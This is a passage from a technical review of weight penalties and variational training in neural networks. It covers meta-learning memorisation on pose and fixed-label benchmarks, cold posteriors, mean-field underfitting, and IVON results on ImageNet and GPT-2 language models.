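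The encoder can get around this limit by computing the angle and passing on only that. An angle to the nearest 10 degrees takes only 3.6 nats, so the penalty on the activations is small. The function that computes the angle is much more complex, because it has to recognise every training object and store its reference pose. A penalty on the weights applies to that function.

The pose experiments fit this explanation, which Yin and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. With the activation penalty, the outcome depended on the learning rate, and runs with lower training loss had higher test error, a sign of memorisation. With the weight penalty, training consistently found a solution that used the examples.

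On a simpler problem, the two penalties did about equally well. Each task was a sine wave, and the input included a code for its height, so the network could ignore the examples. At test time the code was random. In one of two settings, the squared error of MAML fell from 0.46 to 0.17 with the activation penalty and 0.16 with the weight penalty. The error of the CNP fell from 0.91 to 0.10 and 0.11, respectively. The weight penalty pushed the weights attached to the code close to zero, which is direct evidence that it removed the stored task information.

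### Results on poses

The pose labels run from 0 to 10 for a full turn. If the angles are uniform, always predicting 5 gives a mean squared error of 8.33.

| Method | Error on new objects |
|---|---|
| CNP | 8.48 |
| CNP, Bayes by Backprop on all weights | 7.73 |
| CNP, weight decay on all weights | 6.86 |
| CNP, penalty on the encoder only | 2.89 |
| One network trained on all objects, then fine-tuned | 7.33 |
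| MAML | 5.39 |
| MAML, penalty on the encoder only | 2.26 |

The ordinary CNP did no better than a constant guess. Bayes by Backprop on all the weights hardly helped, probably because it also penalised the part of the network that has to process the examples. Even the best result, a squared error of 2.26, corresponds to a typical error of about 54 degrees.

The standard deviation of MAML's error over five runs was 1.31 without the penalty and 0.09 with it. Yin and colleagues observed that training could end in either a solution that memorised or one that adapted, depending on the random start and gradient noise. The memorising solution had the lower training error, so better optimisation alone would not have removed it.

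As β increases, the test error first falls and then rises. When β is small, the network memorises the tasks, and when β is large, the encoder holds too little information to do any task. Yin and colleagues chose β on validation tasks. They add the weight cost, multiplied by β, to the average loss per query rather than the summed loss. With 5,000 training images, a β of 0.001 is therefore equivalent to about 5 on the scale of the summed data cost, if squared error is counted in nats.

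### Results with fixed labels

Yin and colleagues also turned two image benchmarks into memorisation tests by giving every class one fixed label. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters, and MiniImagenet has 100 classes of photographs. The table includes accuracy on training tasks before the network has adapted to any examples. If the network hasn't stored the tasks, this accuracy should be at chance, which is 5% for 20 classes and 20% for five.

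| Test | MAML, before adapting | MAML, new tasks | With penalty, before adapting | With penalty, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 99.2% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 45.1% | 50.7% | 5.0% | 94.1% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot | 99.4% | 26.3% | 20.0% | 43.6% |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 5-shot | 21.0% | 41.6% | 20.2% | 53.8% |

The 1-shot rows are strong evidence that the penalty prevents the network from memorising tasks. In the last row, MAML was already near chance before adapting, but the penalty still raised accuracy by 12 points, so it must also help in some other way. On MiniImagenet the gains are modest in absolute terms, since choosing the most similar example gave 41.1% accuracy with one example per class and 51.0% with five.

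The penalty did no harm when labels were shuffled as usual. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, small values of β gave slightly higher accuracy than plain MAML.

### A bound for new tasks

Yin and colleagues also proved a PAC-Bayes bound for tasks. With n training tasks, K queries in each and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss on a new task is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$\hat e+\sqrt{\frac{C}{2(K-1)}}+\sqrt{\frac{C}{2(n-1)}},\qquad C=\ln\frac{n(K+1)}{\delta}+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

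where ê is the average query loss on the training tasks. The first square root accounts for having few queries and the second for having few tasks. A linear approximation of √C gives the training objective.

The bound motivates the objective but doesn't explain the results of the pose experiment. With 50 tasks, 15 queries and δ = 0.05, it adds 0.90 to the training loss even if the weight cost is zero, and it is vacuous once the weight cost passes 2.2 nats. The proof also assumes the rule for adapting to a task is fixed in advance, whereas the method trains the adapting weights on the same tasks without a penalty.

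### Comparisons with other remedies

Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, changed the data instead of the weights. For each pose task, they added the same random offset to the example and query labels. A network can then predict the query labels only by working out the offset from the examples. With four possible offsets, it must get ln 4 = 1.39 nats from the examples.

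Rajendran and colleagues could not reproduce the error of 2.26 with the published code, though they suspected a setting was wrong. Their results in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* also separate the effect of the noise from that of the penalty. The table gives the error on new objects and includes some figures copied from Yin and colleagues.

| Training | No offsets | Random offsets |
|---|---|---|
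| MAML with weight decay | 5.39 | 4.99 |
| MAML without weight decay | 3.74 | 2.34 |
| MAML, noisy encoder, β = 0 | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| MAML, noisy encoder, β = 0.001 | 2.41 | 1.71 |
| CNP | 8.48 | 2.51 |
| CNP, noisy encoder with penalty | 2.89 | 2.51 |

Weight decay had made the MAML baseline look worse than it should, so the fair comparison is 3.74 against 2.41. About 70% of that improvement remained at β = 0, when the encoder had noisy weights but no penalty. The penalty's clearest effect was to make training reliable, as the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.73 at β = 0 to 0.04 at β = 0.001. The penalty added nothing once the offsets were in place.

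Later tests also found smaller gains on fixed labels. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation*, measured 87.4% for plain MAML and 89.3% with the penalty, whereas the original paper reported 7.8% and 83.3%. Rajendran and colleagues reached 98.1% with plain MAML on an easier five-way version by stopping training early. Fixed labels can therefore lead to memorisation but don't always, and the penalty's benefit depends heavily on how badly the baseline fails.

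Yao and colleagues proposed MetaMix, which trains on blends of examples and queries. On the pose task with 15 examples, the error was 2.41 for MAML, 2.28 with the penalty, 2.15 with random offsets and 2.00 with MetaMix. The penalty gave no consistent gain on predicting the activity of drug compounds. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, instead rewarded MAML for ending with different weights on different tasks, since the weights of a network that has memorised its tasks hardly change from their starting values.

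Gao, Ziesche and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest independent test in *What Matters For Meta-Learning Vision Regression Tasks?*, repeating the 50-object task and building a larger one with 1,350 training objects. The rows below give errors on new objects from familiar categories, as squared errors in the first two rows and in degrees in the others.

| Objects and method | No remedy | Penalty | Random offsets |
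|---|---|---|---|
| 50, MAML | 1.69 | 1.90 | 1.02 |
| 50, CNP with averaging | 5.28 | 2.96 | 1.98 |
| 1,350, MAML | 25.3° | 13.2° | 23.0° |
| 1,350, CNP with maximum | 15.0° | 12.7° | 10.9° |
| 1,350, CNP with attention | 8.2° | 8.9° | 7.9° |

The penalty halved MAML's error on the larger set, but it didn't help the best network, the CNP that uses attention to weight the examples. Combined with image augmentation and offsets, the penalty raised that network's error from 5.8 to 8.3 degrees. Gao and colleagues attribute the increase to underfitting. They also had to tune β carefully, using 0.0001 on the small set and 0.0000001 on the larger one.

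Gao and colleagues doubt that the original pose benchmark can rank methods. Every error on it exceeds 30 degrees, and its loss doesn't account for angles wrapping around, so a prediction of 359 degrees for a true angle of 0 counts as worse than a prediction of 180.

### The same conflict in in-context learning

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. Like a CNP, they can use the examples or rely on information stored in their weights during training. Recent work has mainly studied how the training data affects which of these they do.

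*On the Importance of Gating* (2026) uses a set of fixed points, each with a permanent label of +1 or −1. The model sees several labelled points and must repeat the label shown for one of them, but each shown label is flipped with probability ε. A model that ignores the context and recalls the permanent labels is right 90% of the time at ε = 0.1 and half the time at ε = 0.5. The flips play the same role as the random offsets in the pose task.

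Memorisation can also appear late in training. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes models that first learn the average training task, then approximate a solution that works on new tasks, and finally memorise the training tasks. By the end, the best way to do well on the training objective is to assume that any context comes from one of the training tasks. Unlike the CNP in the pose experiment, such a model still uses the context, but only to choose among the tasks it has memorised.

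*Contrast Matters* (2026) finds that when a language model is fine-tuned, the choice of examples in its context affects whether it learns in its weights, learns from the context or merely copies the context's labels. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures the value of both context and weights by how many bits each saves on held-out queries. A measure like this could show whether a penalty on the weights makes a model rely more on its context. Yin and colleagues could judge this only from accuracy before and after adapting.

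## Test accuracy on ordinary data, and why the full penalty underfits

Penalising every weight barely helped the networks in the pose experiments. The full penalty (β = 1) with a plain Gaussian prior has also done poorly on ordinary image classification, usually giving worse predictions than simpler training methods.

### The prior decides the result on MNIST

Blundell and colleagues compared Bayes by Backprop with ordinary training and dropout on MNIST, using networks with two hidden layers. They trained on 50,000 digits and tuned every method on the same 10,000 held-out digits. The table gives each network's error rate on the 10,000 test digits.

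| Training method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

With a single Gaussian prior, the method did no better than training without regularisation, and it got worse as the network grew. It did best with a prior that mixed a wide and a narrow Gaussian, and then it tied with dropout, which takes about half the computing time. Their error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points, or four test images, and chance alone moves an error rate near 1.3% by about 0.1 points on a test set of this size.

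### Poor code lengths on CIFAR-10

The weight cost plus the data cost is the length of a message, so a network trained to minimise this sum should at least give a short message. Blier and Ollivier tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, comparing the result with a code that never sends the weights.

1. The sender sends the first 10 labels with the uniform code, which takes about 33 bits.
2. The sender and the receiver each train the same network on those 10 images, using the same random numbers, so both end up with the same weights.
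3. The sender encodes the labels of the next 10 images with the probabilities that this network gives them.
4. Both sides retrain on all 20 images, and the process repeats with blocks that double in size until all 50,000 labels have arrived.

This is called a prequential code. Its length depends on how well the network predicts each block before seeing it.

| Code | MNIST, kilobits | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
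|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational (Gaussian weights, β = 1) | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The variational code was about twice as long as the prequential one on CIFAR-10 and five times as long on MNIST, although its training objective was the code length itself. (The running text of the paper gives the variational networks lower accuracies, 95.5% and 61.6%.)

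The best variational code used a small convolutional network with 6 and 16 filters in its two convolutional layers. The best prequential code used a much larger one with 13 convolutional layers, trained with dropout and with randomly altered copies of the images. Part of the accuracy gap therefore comes from the choice of network. But Blier and Ollivier tried several designs for the variational code, and the small ones gave the shortest messages, so the penalty itself favoured small networks. They also made predictions with one random draw of the weights instead of the means, which lowers accuracy a little.

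Blier and Ollivier interpret the prequential code length minus the final training loss as the information that the trained weights hold about the labels. By that measure, the network with 93.3% accuracy holds at most 45.3 kilobits, or 31,400 nats. That is 0.63 nats per training image, compared with 2.30 nats in a ten-class label. A good classifier therefore doesn't need much information about its training labels, but the independent Gaussians need too many nats to express it.

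### A million weights and 138,000 nats

The full penalty is severe because the KL divergence of many precise weights can far exceed what a network gains by fitting the labels. Under a prior of width 1, a weight with a mean near zero and a width of 0.1 has a KL divergence of 1.81 nats, so a million such weights add up to 1.8 million nats. Fitting all 60,000 MNIST training labels can reduce the data term by at most 60,000 × ln 10 ≈ 138,000 nats compared with guessing evenly. At β = 1, at most about 76,000 of the million weights can therefore be this precise before the network does worse on the objective than one that guesses evenly.

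The other weights have to stay close to the prior, where they add noise. Suppose a hidden unit has 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1. A weight with mean 0.5 and width 0.1 takes 1.93 nats, and the labels carry enough information for about 71 such weights in every 1,000. Together they add at most 36 to the unit's input, while the other 929 add noise with a standard deviation of √929 ≈ 30. Weights can also have intermediate widths, but the limit on their total information stays the same.

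This probably explains the MNIST results. Adding units adds noisy weights, while the information in the labels stays the same, so the error under the Gaussian prior rises with network size. The mixture prior lets weights stay at zero with almost no noise. Under an equal mixture of widths 1 and 0.0025, a weight at zero adds about 0.69 nats to the penalty whether its own width is 1 or 0.0025, so the narrower width adds no extra penalty.

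A narrower single Gaussian also reduces the noise, but it penalises large weights heavily. Blier and Ollivier used a prior of width 0.05, under which a weight with mean 0.5 adds 50 nats to the penalty. They got similar results with other widths and doubted that the choice of prior was a key factor. They did not report testing a mixture with a narrow peak, so their doubt is compatible with the MNIST results.

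### Switching off hidden units

Training can also remove noise by switching off whole units, which Trippe and Turner called over-pruning and found on the Boston house prices. If a unit has 1,000 incoming weights of width 0.1 and ten outgoing weights, one for each class, holding the outgoing weights at zero with a width of 0.01 adds about 41 nats to the penalty. The incoming weights can then return to the prior, which removes about 1,800 nats.

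The gain depends on a unit having many more incoming than outgoing weights, so it is largest in the last hidden layer. In the middle of a deep network, a unit may have 1,000 of each. Holding the outgoing weights at zero would add about 4,100 nats, more than the incoming weights would save.

Trippe and Turner tested whether learning the noise widths helps. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on six small data sets with numerical outputs, using noise of one fixed width, noise with a learned width for each weight, and noise with learned correlations inside each layer. The table gives the loss on test data in nats per example, where lower is better. The last column, taken from an earlier paper, gives the loss for weights sampled from the Bayesian posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate method that doesn't assume the posterior is Gaussian.

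| Data set | Fixed width | Learned widths | Learned correlations | HMC sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 2.54 | 2.62 | 2.89 | 2.27 |
| Concrete strength | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.24 | 2.72 |
| Energy use | 0.58 | 0.57 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| Power plant output | 2.78 | 2.79 | 2.83 | 2.70 |
| Wine quality | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.26 | 1.62 |

Gaussians with one fixed width are a special case of Gaussians with learned widths, and independent noise is a special case of correlated noise. The more flexible families can therefore reach a lower total objective, yet correlated noise, the most flexible, predicted worst on all six data sets. Fixed widths did better than learned widths on four data sets, but only the lead on the yacht data is clearly larger than the measurement error. Trippe and Turner also tuned the fixed width on held-out data. They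 couldn't use the local reparameterisation trick with correlated noise, so its gradients were probably noisier.

Their explanation is that fixed noise cannot prune, because an outgoing weight cannot become precise enough to silence a unit. They therefore see the heavy pruning in Blundell and colleagues' network as a shortcoming of variational training. The pruning results can't settle this, because removing 95% of the weights after training shows only that the trained network didn't rely on them, and one that used them might have predicted better.

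### Wide networks that ignore the data

*Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proved that scaling the prior down as the network grows is not enough to solve the noise problem. The networks it studies divide each hidden layer's contribution by √M, where M is the number of units per layer, so the noise from unused weights does not grow with width. The proof covers odd activation functions, those with φ(−z) = −φ(z), such as tanh, and assumes numerical outputs with Gaussian noise of a fixed standard deviation.

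As M grows, the predictions of the best possible mean-field q approach those of the prior, whatever the training data. Here is the argument for one hidden layer.

1. The average output is a sum over hidden units of the mean outgoing weight times the unit's average activation, divided by √M.
2. If a unit's incoming weights have zero mean, its average activation is zero, because the activation function is odd. A useful average output therefore needs nonzero means on both sides of the unit.
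3. Under a prior of width 1, the weight cost includes half the sum of the squared means. A given number of nats therefore limits the total size of the means, however many weights there are.
4. The best q must do at least as well on the objective as the prior, so its weight cost cannot exceed what it saves on the data cost. That saving has a limit that does not grow with M.

Together these steps give a bound on the average output for an input x with D numbers:

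$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{q}[f(x)]\big|\;\le\;\frac23\sqrt{\frac{1+\lVert x\rVert^2/D}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

With a weight cost of 100 nats and inputs of typical size 1, the average output is at most 0.94 for a network with 10,000 hidden units and 0.094 for one with a million. With Gaussian output noise, the weight cost also tends to zero as the network gets wider, so very wide networks end up much like the useless minimum-cost network of 1993.

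Coker and colleagues confirmed the underfitting with two training points whose targets were −1 and +1. With more than about 1,000 hidden units, the trained network's average prediction was within about 0.01 of zero. The exact Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide network fits both points, so the underfitting comes from restricting the noise to independent Gaussians while applying the full penalty.

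The theorem does not cover the networks that people usually train. The bound for one hidden layer is useful only when the number of hidden units is much larger than the square of the number of training examples, which for 50,000 examples means billions of units. The theorem also fails for ReLU units. Coker and colleagues constructed a data set that a ReLU network with about four million hidden units could still fit. On ordinary data sets, though, ReLU networks also fit worse as they grew wider, and the reason is still unclear.

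One argument for independent noise in deep networks is that several layers can produce correlations that one layer lacks. *Liberty or Depth* (Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020) showed how this happens. Suppose the input passes through weights a and b, and both results then pass through a shared weight c. The combined weights ca and cb are correlated even if the noise in a, b and c is independent, because both contain c. With three or more layers, correlations can appear between every pair of combined weights. The paper also proved that a sufficiently wide mean-field network with two hidden layers can match any posterior distribution of predictions as closely as desired.

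This proves that a good q exists. Coker and colleagues reply that optimising the training objective need not lead to it, and in their setting the q with the best objective value ignores the data. The results are compatible, and the second matters more for training. However, small networks in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments lost less from the mean-field assumption as they became deeper, so depth may help at practical sizes.

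Symmetry also pushes q towards the prior. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the outputs unchanged, so the exact posterior has many equivalent peaks that one Gaussian with independent noise cannot cover. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, showed that this mismatch adds a gap to the objective, and that the gap vanishes when q returns to the prior. Learning anything from the data therefore adds a penalty unrelated to information about the data.

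### Smaller β and cold posteriors

The usual remedy is to reduce β. In the count above, a million weights at 1.93 nats each would be worth keeping at a β below about 0.07, if they saved nearly all of the 138,000 nats. Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion for very wide two-layer networks in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*. They find that the data term and the weight penalty balance only if the penalty is rescaled according to the ratio of training examples to neurons. No single β can then be right for networks of all sizes.

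Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, collected the values other researchers had used. Guodong Zhang and others used 1/2 and 1/10 in 2018, Osawa and others used 1/5 and 1/10 in 2019, and Ashukha and others used values from 0.00001 to 0.001 in 2020. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well without such an adjustment. Some adjustments were accidental. In one paper that sampled networks from the posterior, a programming mistake effectively counted the data 1/T times, with T = 1/√N.

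Their own experiments sampled weights from the Bayesian posterior with a Markov chain method instead of using a Gaussian q. The method adds noise to ordinary training so that the weights wander through the posterior. They averaged the sampled networks' predictions. A temperature T set how widely the weights wandered. Setting T = 1 samples from the posterior given by Bayes' rule, and a lower T samples from a cold posterior, which is more concentrated on weights with a low loss.

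On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 at T = 1 predicted worse than the same network after ordinary training, which reached 92.2% accuracy. Accuracy and test loss improved clearly below T = 0.1 and stayed good down to T = 0.0001. A network that classified film reviews as positive or negative did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2. Independent Gaussian noise therefore isn't the only cause of underfitting under the full penalty.

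Wenzel and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time.

- **The sampler.** On artificial data drawn from the prior, where T = 1 must be best on average, the sampler did best at T = 1 and agreed with HMC.
- **Too few samples.** Extrapolating to an infinite number of sampled networks at T = 1 still gave a worse test loss than a cold posterior.
- **The width of the prior.** The effect remained at every prior width they tried.
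- **The size of the network.** In fully connected networks, the best temperature fell as they added layers or units.
- **The amount of data.** With few training images, the posterior at T = 1 lost accuracy more gradually than ordinary training did. For film reviews, it deteriorated faster.

The result for network size is consistent with the comparison between the number of weights and the number of labels. The result for small training sets is mixed, so it only partly supports Hinton and van Camp's expectation that the penalty helps most when data are scarce.

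### Cooling the likelihood or the whole posterior

A small β and a low temperature are not quite the same remedy. The KL divergence has two parts, the average of −ln p(w) and minus the entropy H(q), which measures how spread out q is. For a Gaussian weight, the entropy is ln σ plus a constant. The usual β multiplies both parts:

$$\text{data cost}+\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q}[-\ln p(w)]-H(q)\Big)$$

Cooling the whole posterior, as Wenzel and colleagues did, raises the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T. Approximating that posterior with q gives the objective

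$$\text{data cost}+\mathbb{E}_{q}[-\ln p(w)]-T\,H(q)$$

Here the pull on the means towards zero stays at full strength, and only the reward for noise shrinks. In the first objective, β tempers only the likelihood, as Wenzel and colleagues show in an appendix.

With a Gaussian prior, cooling the whole posterior to T gives the same q as setting β = T and narrowing the prior from width s to s√T. This is because raising a Gaussian of width s to the power 1/T gives a Gaussian of width s√T, apart from a constant factor. At T = 0.01, a prior of width 1 becomes one of width 0.1.

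The formula for the settled width shows where the difference arises. The table gives the mean and width of a weight for three curvatures h of the data cost. The prior has width 1, and the data cost is lowest when the weight is 0.5. When h = 0, the weight does not affect the data cost.

| Curvature h | Standard objective | β = 0.1 | Whole posterior at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.495, width 0.10 | 0.4995, width 0.03 | 0.495, width 0.03 |
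| 1 | 0.25, width 0.71 | 0.45, width 0.30 | 0.25, width 0.22 |
| 0 | 0, width 1.00 | 0, width 1.00 | 0, width 0.32 |

The useful weights come out almost the same whether β is 0.1 or the whole posterior is cold, but the unused weights keep all their noise in the first case and lose most of it in the second. Noise from weights near the prior is a large part of the problem, so a temperature that works in cold-posterior experiments may not work as a value of β. Researchers can make the two methods match by narrowing the prior as they lower β.

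### Why cooling helps

If the model and prior were right and the calculation exact, T = 1 would be best on average. The success of cold posteriors means that at least one of these conditions fails, and researchers disagree about which.

Data augmentation is one possible reason the full penalty underfits. Wenzel and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images after flipping them at random and shifting them by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 versions of each photograph. The objective counts each photograph once, although its versions hold more evidence than one image and less than 162 independent ones. Osawa and others used this argument to justify setting β to 1/5 or 1/10. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) report in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* that augmentation caused most of the cold posterior effect in the 2021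 experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, which used very accurate sampling. Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect can remain even when the model treats augmentation in a principled way. Augmentation also can't explain the effect on film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues did not use it.

The prior is another possible cause. Wenzel and colleagues drew random weights from the usual Gaussian prior of width 1 and ran the ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 training images. Each random network gave high probability to the same few classes for nearly every image, so this prior favours functions that are unlikely to be good classifiers. Changing its width did not help, but Fortuin and colleagues reported in 2022 that heavier-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights, improved predictions and weakened the effect when they sampled from the posterior.

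In the thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Zhang (2024) argues that when the prior or likelihood is wrong, cooling helps only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits the training data. Zhang also shows that a posterior with a tempered likelihood is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different combination of likelihood and prior. In regression, for example, raising a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance v to the power 1/β gives a Gaussian with variance βv, so lowering β amounts to assuming that the training labels are less noisy. Choosing β on held-out data is then a way of choosing a better model. This answers the objection that a cold posterior abandons Bayes' rule, but it doesn't explain why the original model underfits.

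Independent noise can make cooling useful even when the model and prior are exactly right. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved this for linear regression in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. Take the earlier pair of weights, where only the sum affects the loss, with curvature 99 and a prior of width 1. Independent noise gives each weight a variance of 0.01, so their sum and difference each have a variance of 0.02. Under the exact posterior, the sum has a variance of about 0.01 and the difference has a variance of 2. The mean-field q therefore has far too little variance in the difference, which doesn't affect the training loss, and too much in the sum, which determines every prediction on similar data.

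For any training set in their setting, the mean-field predictions are on average at least as uncertain as the exact ones over inputs distributed like the training data. Cooling the whole posterior multiplies every variance by T, so T = 0.5 corrects the variance of the sum in the example but makes the variance of the difference less accurate. Odgers and colleagues found that temperatures above 1 can be better for inputs unlike the training data. The excess uncertainty grows with the number of weights. Suppose 1,000 weights contribute equally to a prediction whose variance is 1 under the prior, and the data reduce that variance to 0.01 under the exact posterior. With independent noise, it falls only to 0.91.

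Cheng and colleagues compared these explanations using seven approximate methods on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. They tried four families of prior, from the Gaussian to the heavy-tailed Cauchy, at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001, without data augmentation.

The family of prior made almost no difference within any method, while the choice of method and the temperature mattered much more. The mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON (the optimiser from the noisy-label experiments), depended strongly on temperature and were the least accurate even at their best temperatures. Methods that train several networks and push them apart depended less on temperature and often matched or beat ordinary training. The experiments used no data augmentation, so augmentation can't explain why the mean-field methods depended so strongly on temperature. This supports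 the explanation based on independent noise.

The evidence against the prior is weaker. Cheng and colleagues kept the settings of each prior fixed and tuned the other settings only briefly, and none of their four priors resembles the mixture with a very narrow peak that worked on MNIST. A poor prior, unmodelled augmentation and the mean-field assumption could also act together to lower the best temperature.

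### What a small β does to memorisation

Reducing β weakens the argument that the penalty prevents memorisation. At β = 0.1, the objective is proportional to the length of a message that contains ten copies of every label and one copy of the weights. Storing a random ten-class label takes at least 2.30 nats in the weights, but it shortens each of the ten copies by 2.30 nats.

Memorising a label reduces the objective if it adds less than 2.30/β nats to the information in the weights. The table gives this limit per label and for all 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels together.

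| β | Limit per label, in nats | Limit for 50,000 labels, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 115,000 |
| 0.2 | 11.5 | 576,000 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 1.2 million |
| 0.001 | 2,300 | 115 million |

At 1.93 nats per weight, the information in the small Inception network's weights would total 3.2 million nats. That is above the limit at β = 0.1 and far below it at β = 0.001. With the smallest values in Wenzel and colleagues' list, the penalty could hardly stop a network from storing every label.

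At intermediate values of β, whether a network memorises random labels depends on how inefficiently its weights store them. In Dziugaite and Roy's random-label experiment, the information penalty before scaling by β was about ten times the information the network needed to store, so memorisation might stop lowering the total loss at a β near 0.1. But the networks that Achille and Soatto trained on random labels began to memorise when β fell just below 1. Inefficient storage also raises the penalty on useful information, so a network that resists memorisation at β = 0.1 for this reason may also underfit.

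A PAC-Bayes bound holds at any β because it depends only on the q that training produces. But a smaller β usually gives a larger weight cost and a looser guarantee, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found on MNIST.

Some set-ups may limit memorisation without losing accuracy. In Achille and Soatto's experiment with true CIFAR-10 labels, test accuracy was highest near β = 1. They multiplied each weight by its noise, so a weight near zero added almost no noise, as under the mixture prior on MNIST. If noise from unused weights is the main reason why the full penalty underfits, methods that let those weights add almost no noise should be able to keep β close to 1. Testing this would require measuring both accuracy and memorised wrong labels on the same networks. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy, test loss and calibration, none of which shows how many individual labels a network has memorised.

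## Results in large networks and language models

The noisy-label experiments of Yang and colleagues used IVON (improved variational online Newton). *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) introduced this optimiser to train networks of up to 773 million weights with learned noise. At the time, no method that minimised the variational objective could train a language model from scratch with about as much compute as ordinary training. Some researchers doubted that any method would, partly because of results such as those of Trippe and Turner and of Coker and colleagues.

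### Computing the widths instead of training them

Most large networks are trained with Adam or AdamW, a variant that handles weight decay differently. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and it takes smaller steps where the squared gradient is large. IVON replaces the squared gradient with the curvature of the loss. The curvature also determines the best noise width, so IVON doesn't have to train and store a second number for each weight.

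1. Draw the weights w as in Bayes by Backprop, each from a Gaussian with mean m and width σ.
2. Run a minibatch with these weights and backpropagate to get the gradient g of the average loss.
3. Estimate the curvature for each weight as g(w − m)/σ².
4. Add the new values to the running averages of the gradient, ḡ, and the curvature, h.
5. Move the mean by −α(ḡ + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate and δ the weight decay.
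6. Set the width to σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)), where λ is normally the number of training examples.

Step 3 works because the slope of a parabola equals its curvature times the distance from the bottom. Suppose the curvature is 2, σ is 0.1 and the mean is at the bottom. At a draw 0.05 from the mean, the slope is 0.1, so the curvature estimate is 0.1 × 0.05/0.01 = 0.5. At a draw 0.2 from the mean, the estimate is 8. The average over many draws is 2, but single estimates vary so much that the running average has to change very slowly. In the CIFAR experiments, each new estimate made up only 0.00001 of the average.

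An estimate can also be negative, and a negative running average could leave the width undefined. IVON therefore adds a small correction in step 4. Lin and others proved in 2020 that this correction prevents the problem.

VOGN, a 2019 method by Osawa and others, estimated curvature from the squared gradient of each example, which standard software does not compute separately. Training a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 took 0.68 hours with VOGN and 0.38 hours with AdamW or IVON. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) states that IVON needs the same amount of computation as Adam. That holds for the ResNet-20 but understates IVON's training time for language models. Shen and colleagues measured 18.5 hours with IVON and 15.0 with AdamW for a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights, and 44.7 and 37.5 hours for one with 355 million.

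### ImageNet and GPT-2

IVON minimises λ times the average loss plus the weight cost. Since the data cost is N times the average loss, where N is the number of training examples, the penalty weight is β = N/λ. On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues set λ to the number of training images, 1,281,167, so β = 1. Their weight decay corresponds to a prior of width 0.125.

The ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights and was trained for 200 epochs. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the probability a network gives its answers and the share of those answers that are correct. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is usually a stronger baseline than AdamW for image classifiers.

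| Training method | Test accuracy | Test loss in nats | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.16% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.63% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights | 77.30% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, average of 64 draws | 77.46% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

IVON's lead over SGD is real but modest, since SGD's accuracy varied by 0.45 points between runs. IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, the usual way to keep a ResNet's activations on a common scale. These networks used a different kind of normalisation.

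The language models followed the GPT-2 design and trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each run processed 49.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), passing over the text several times. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Weights | AdamW, validation perplexity | IVON, validation perplexity | Gain in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 |
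| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 |

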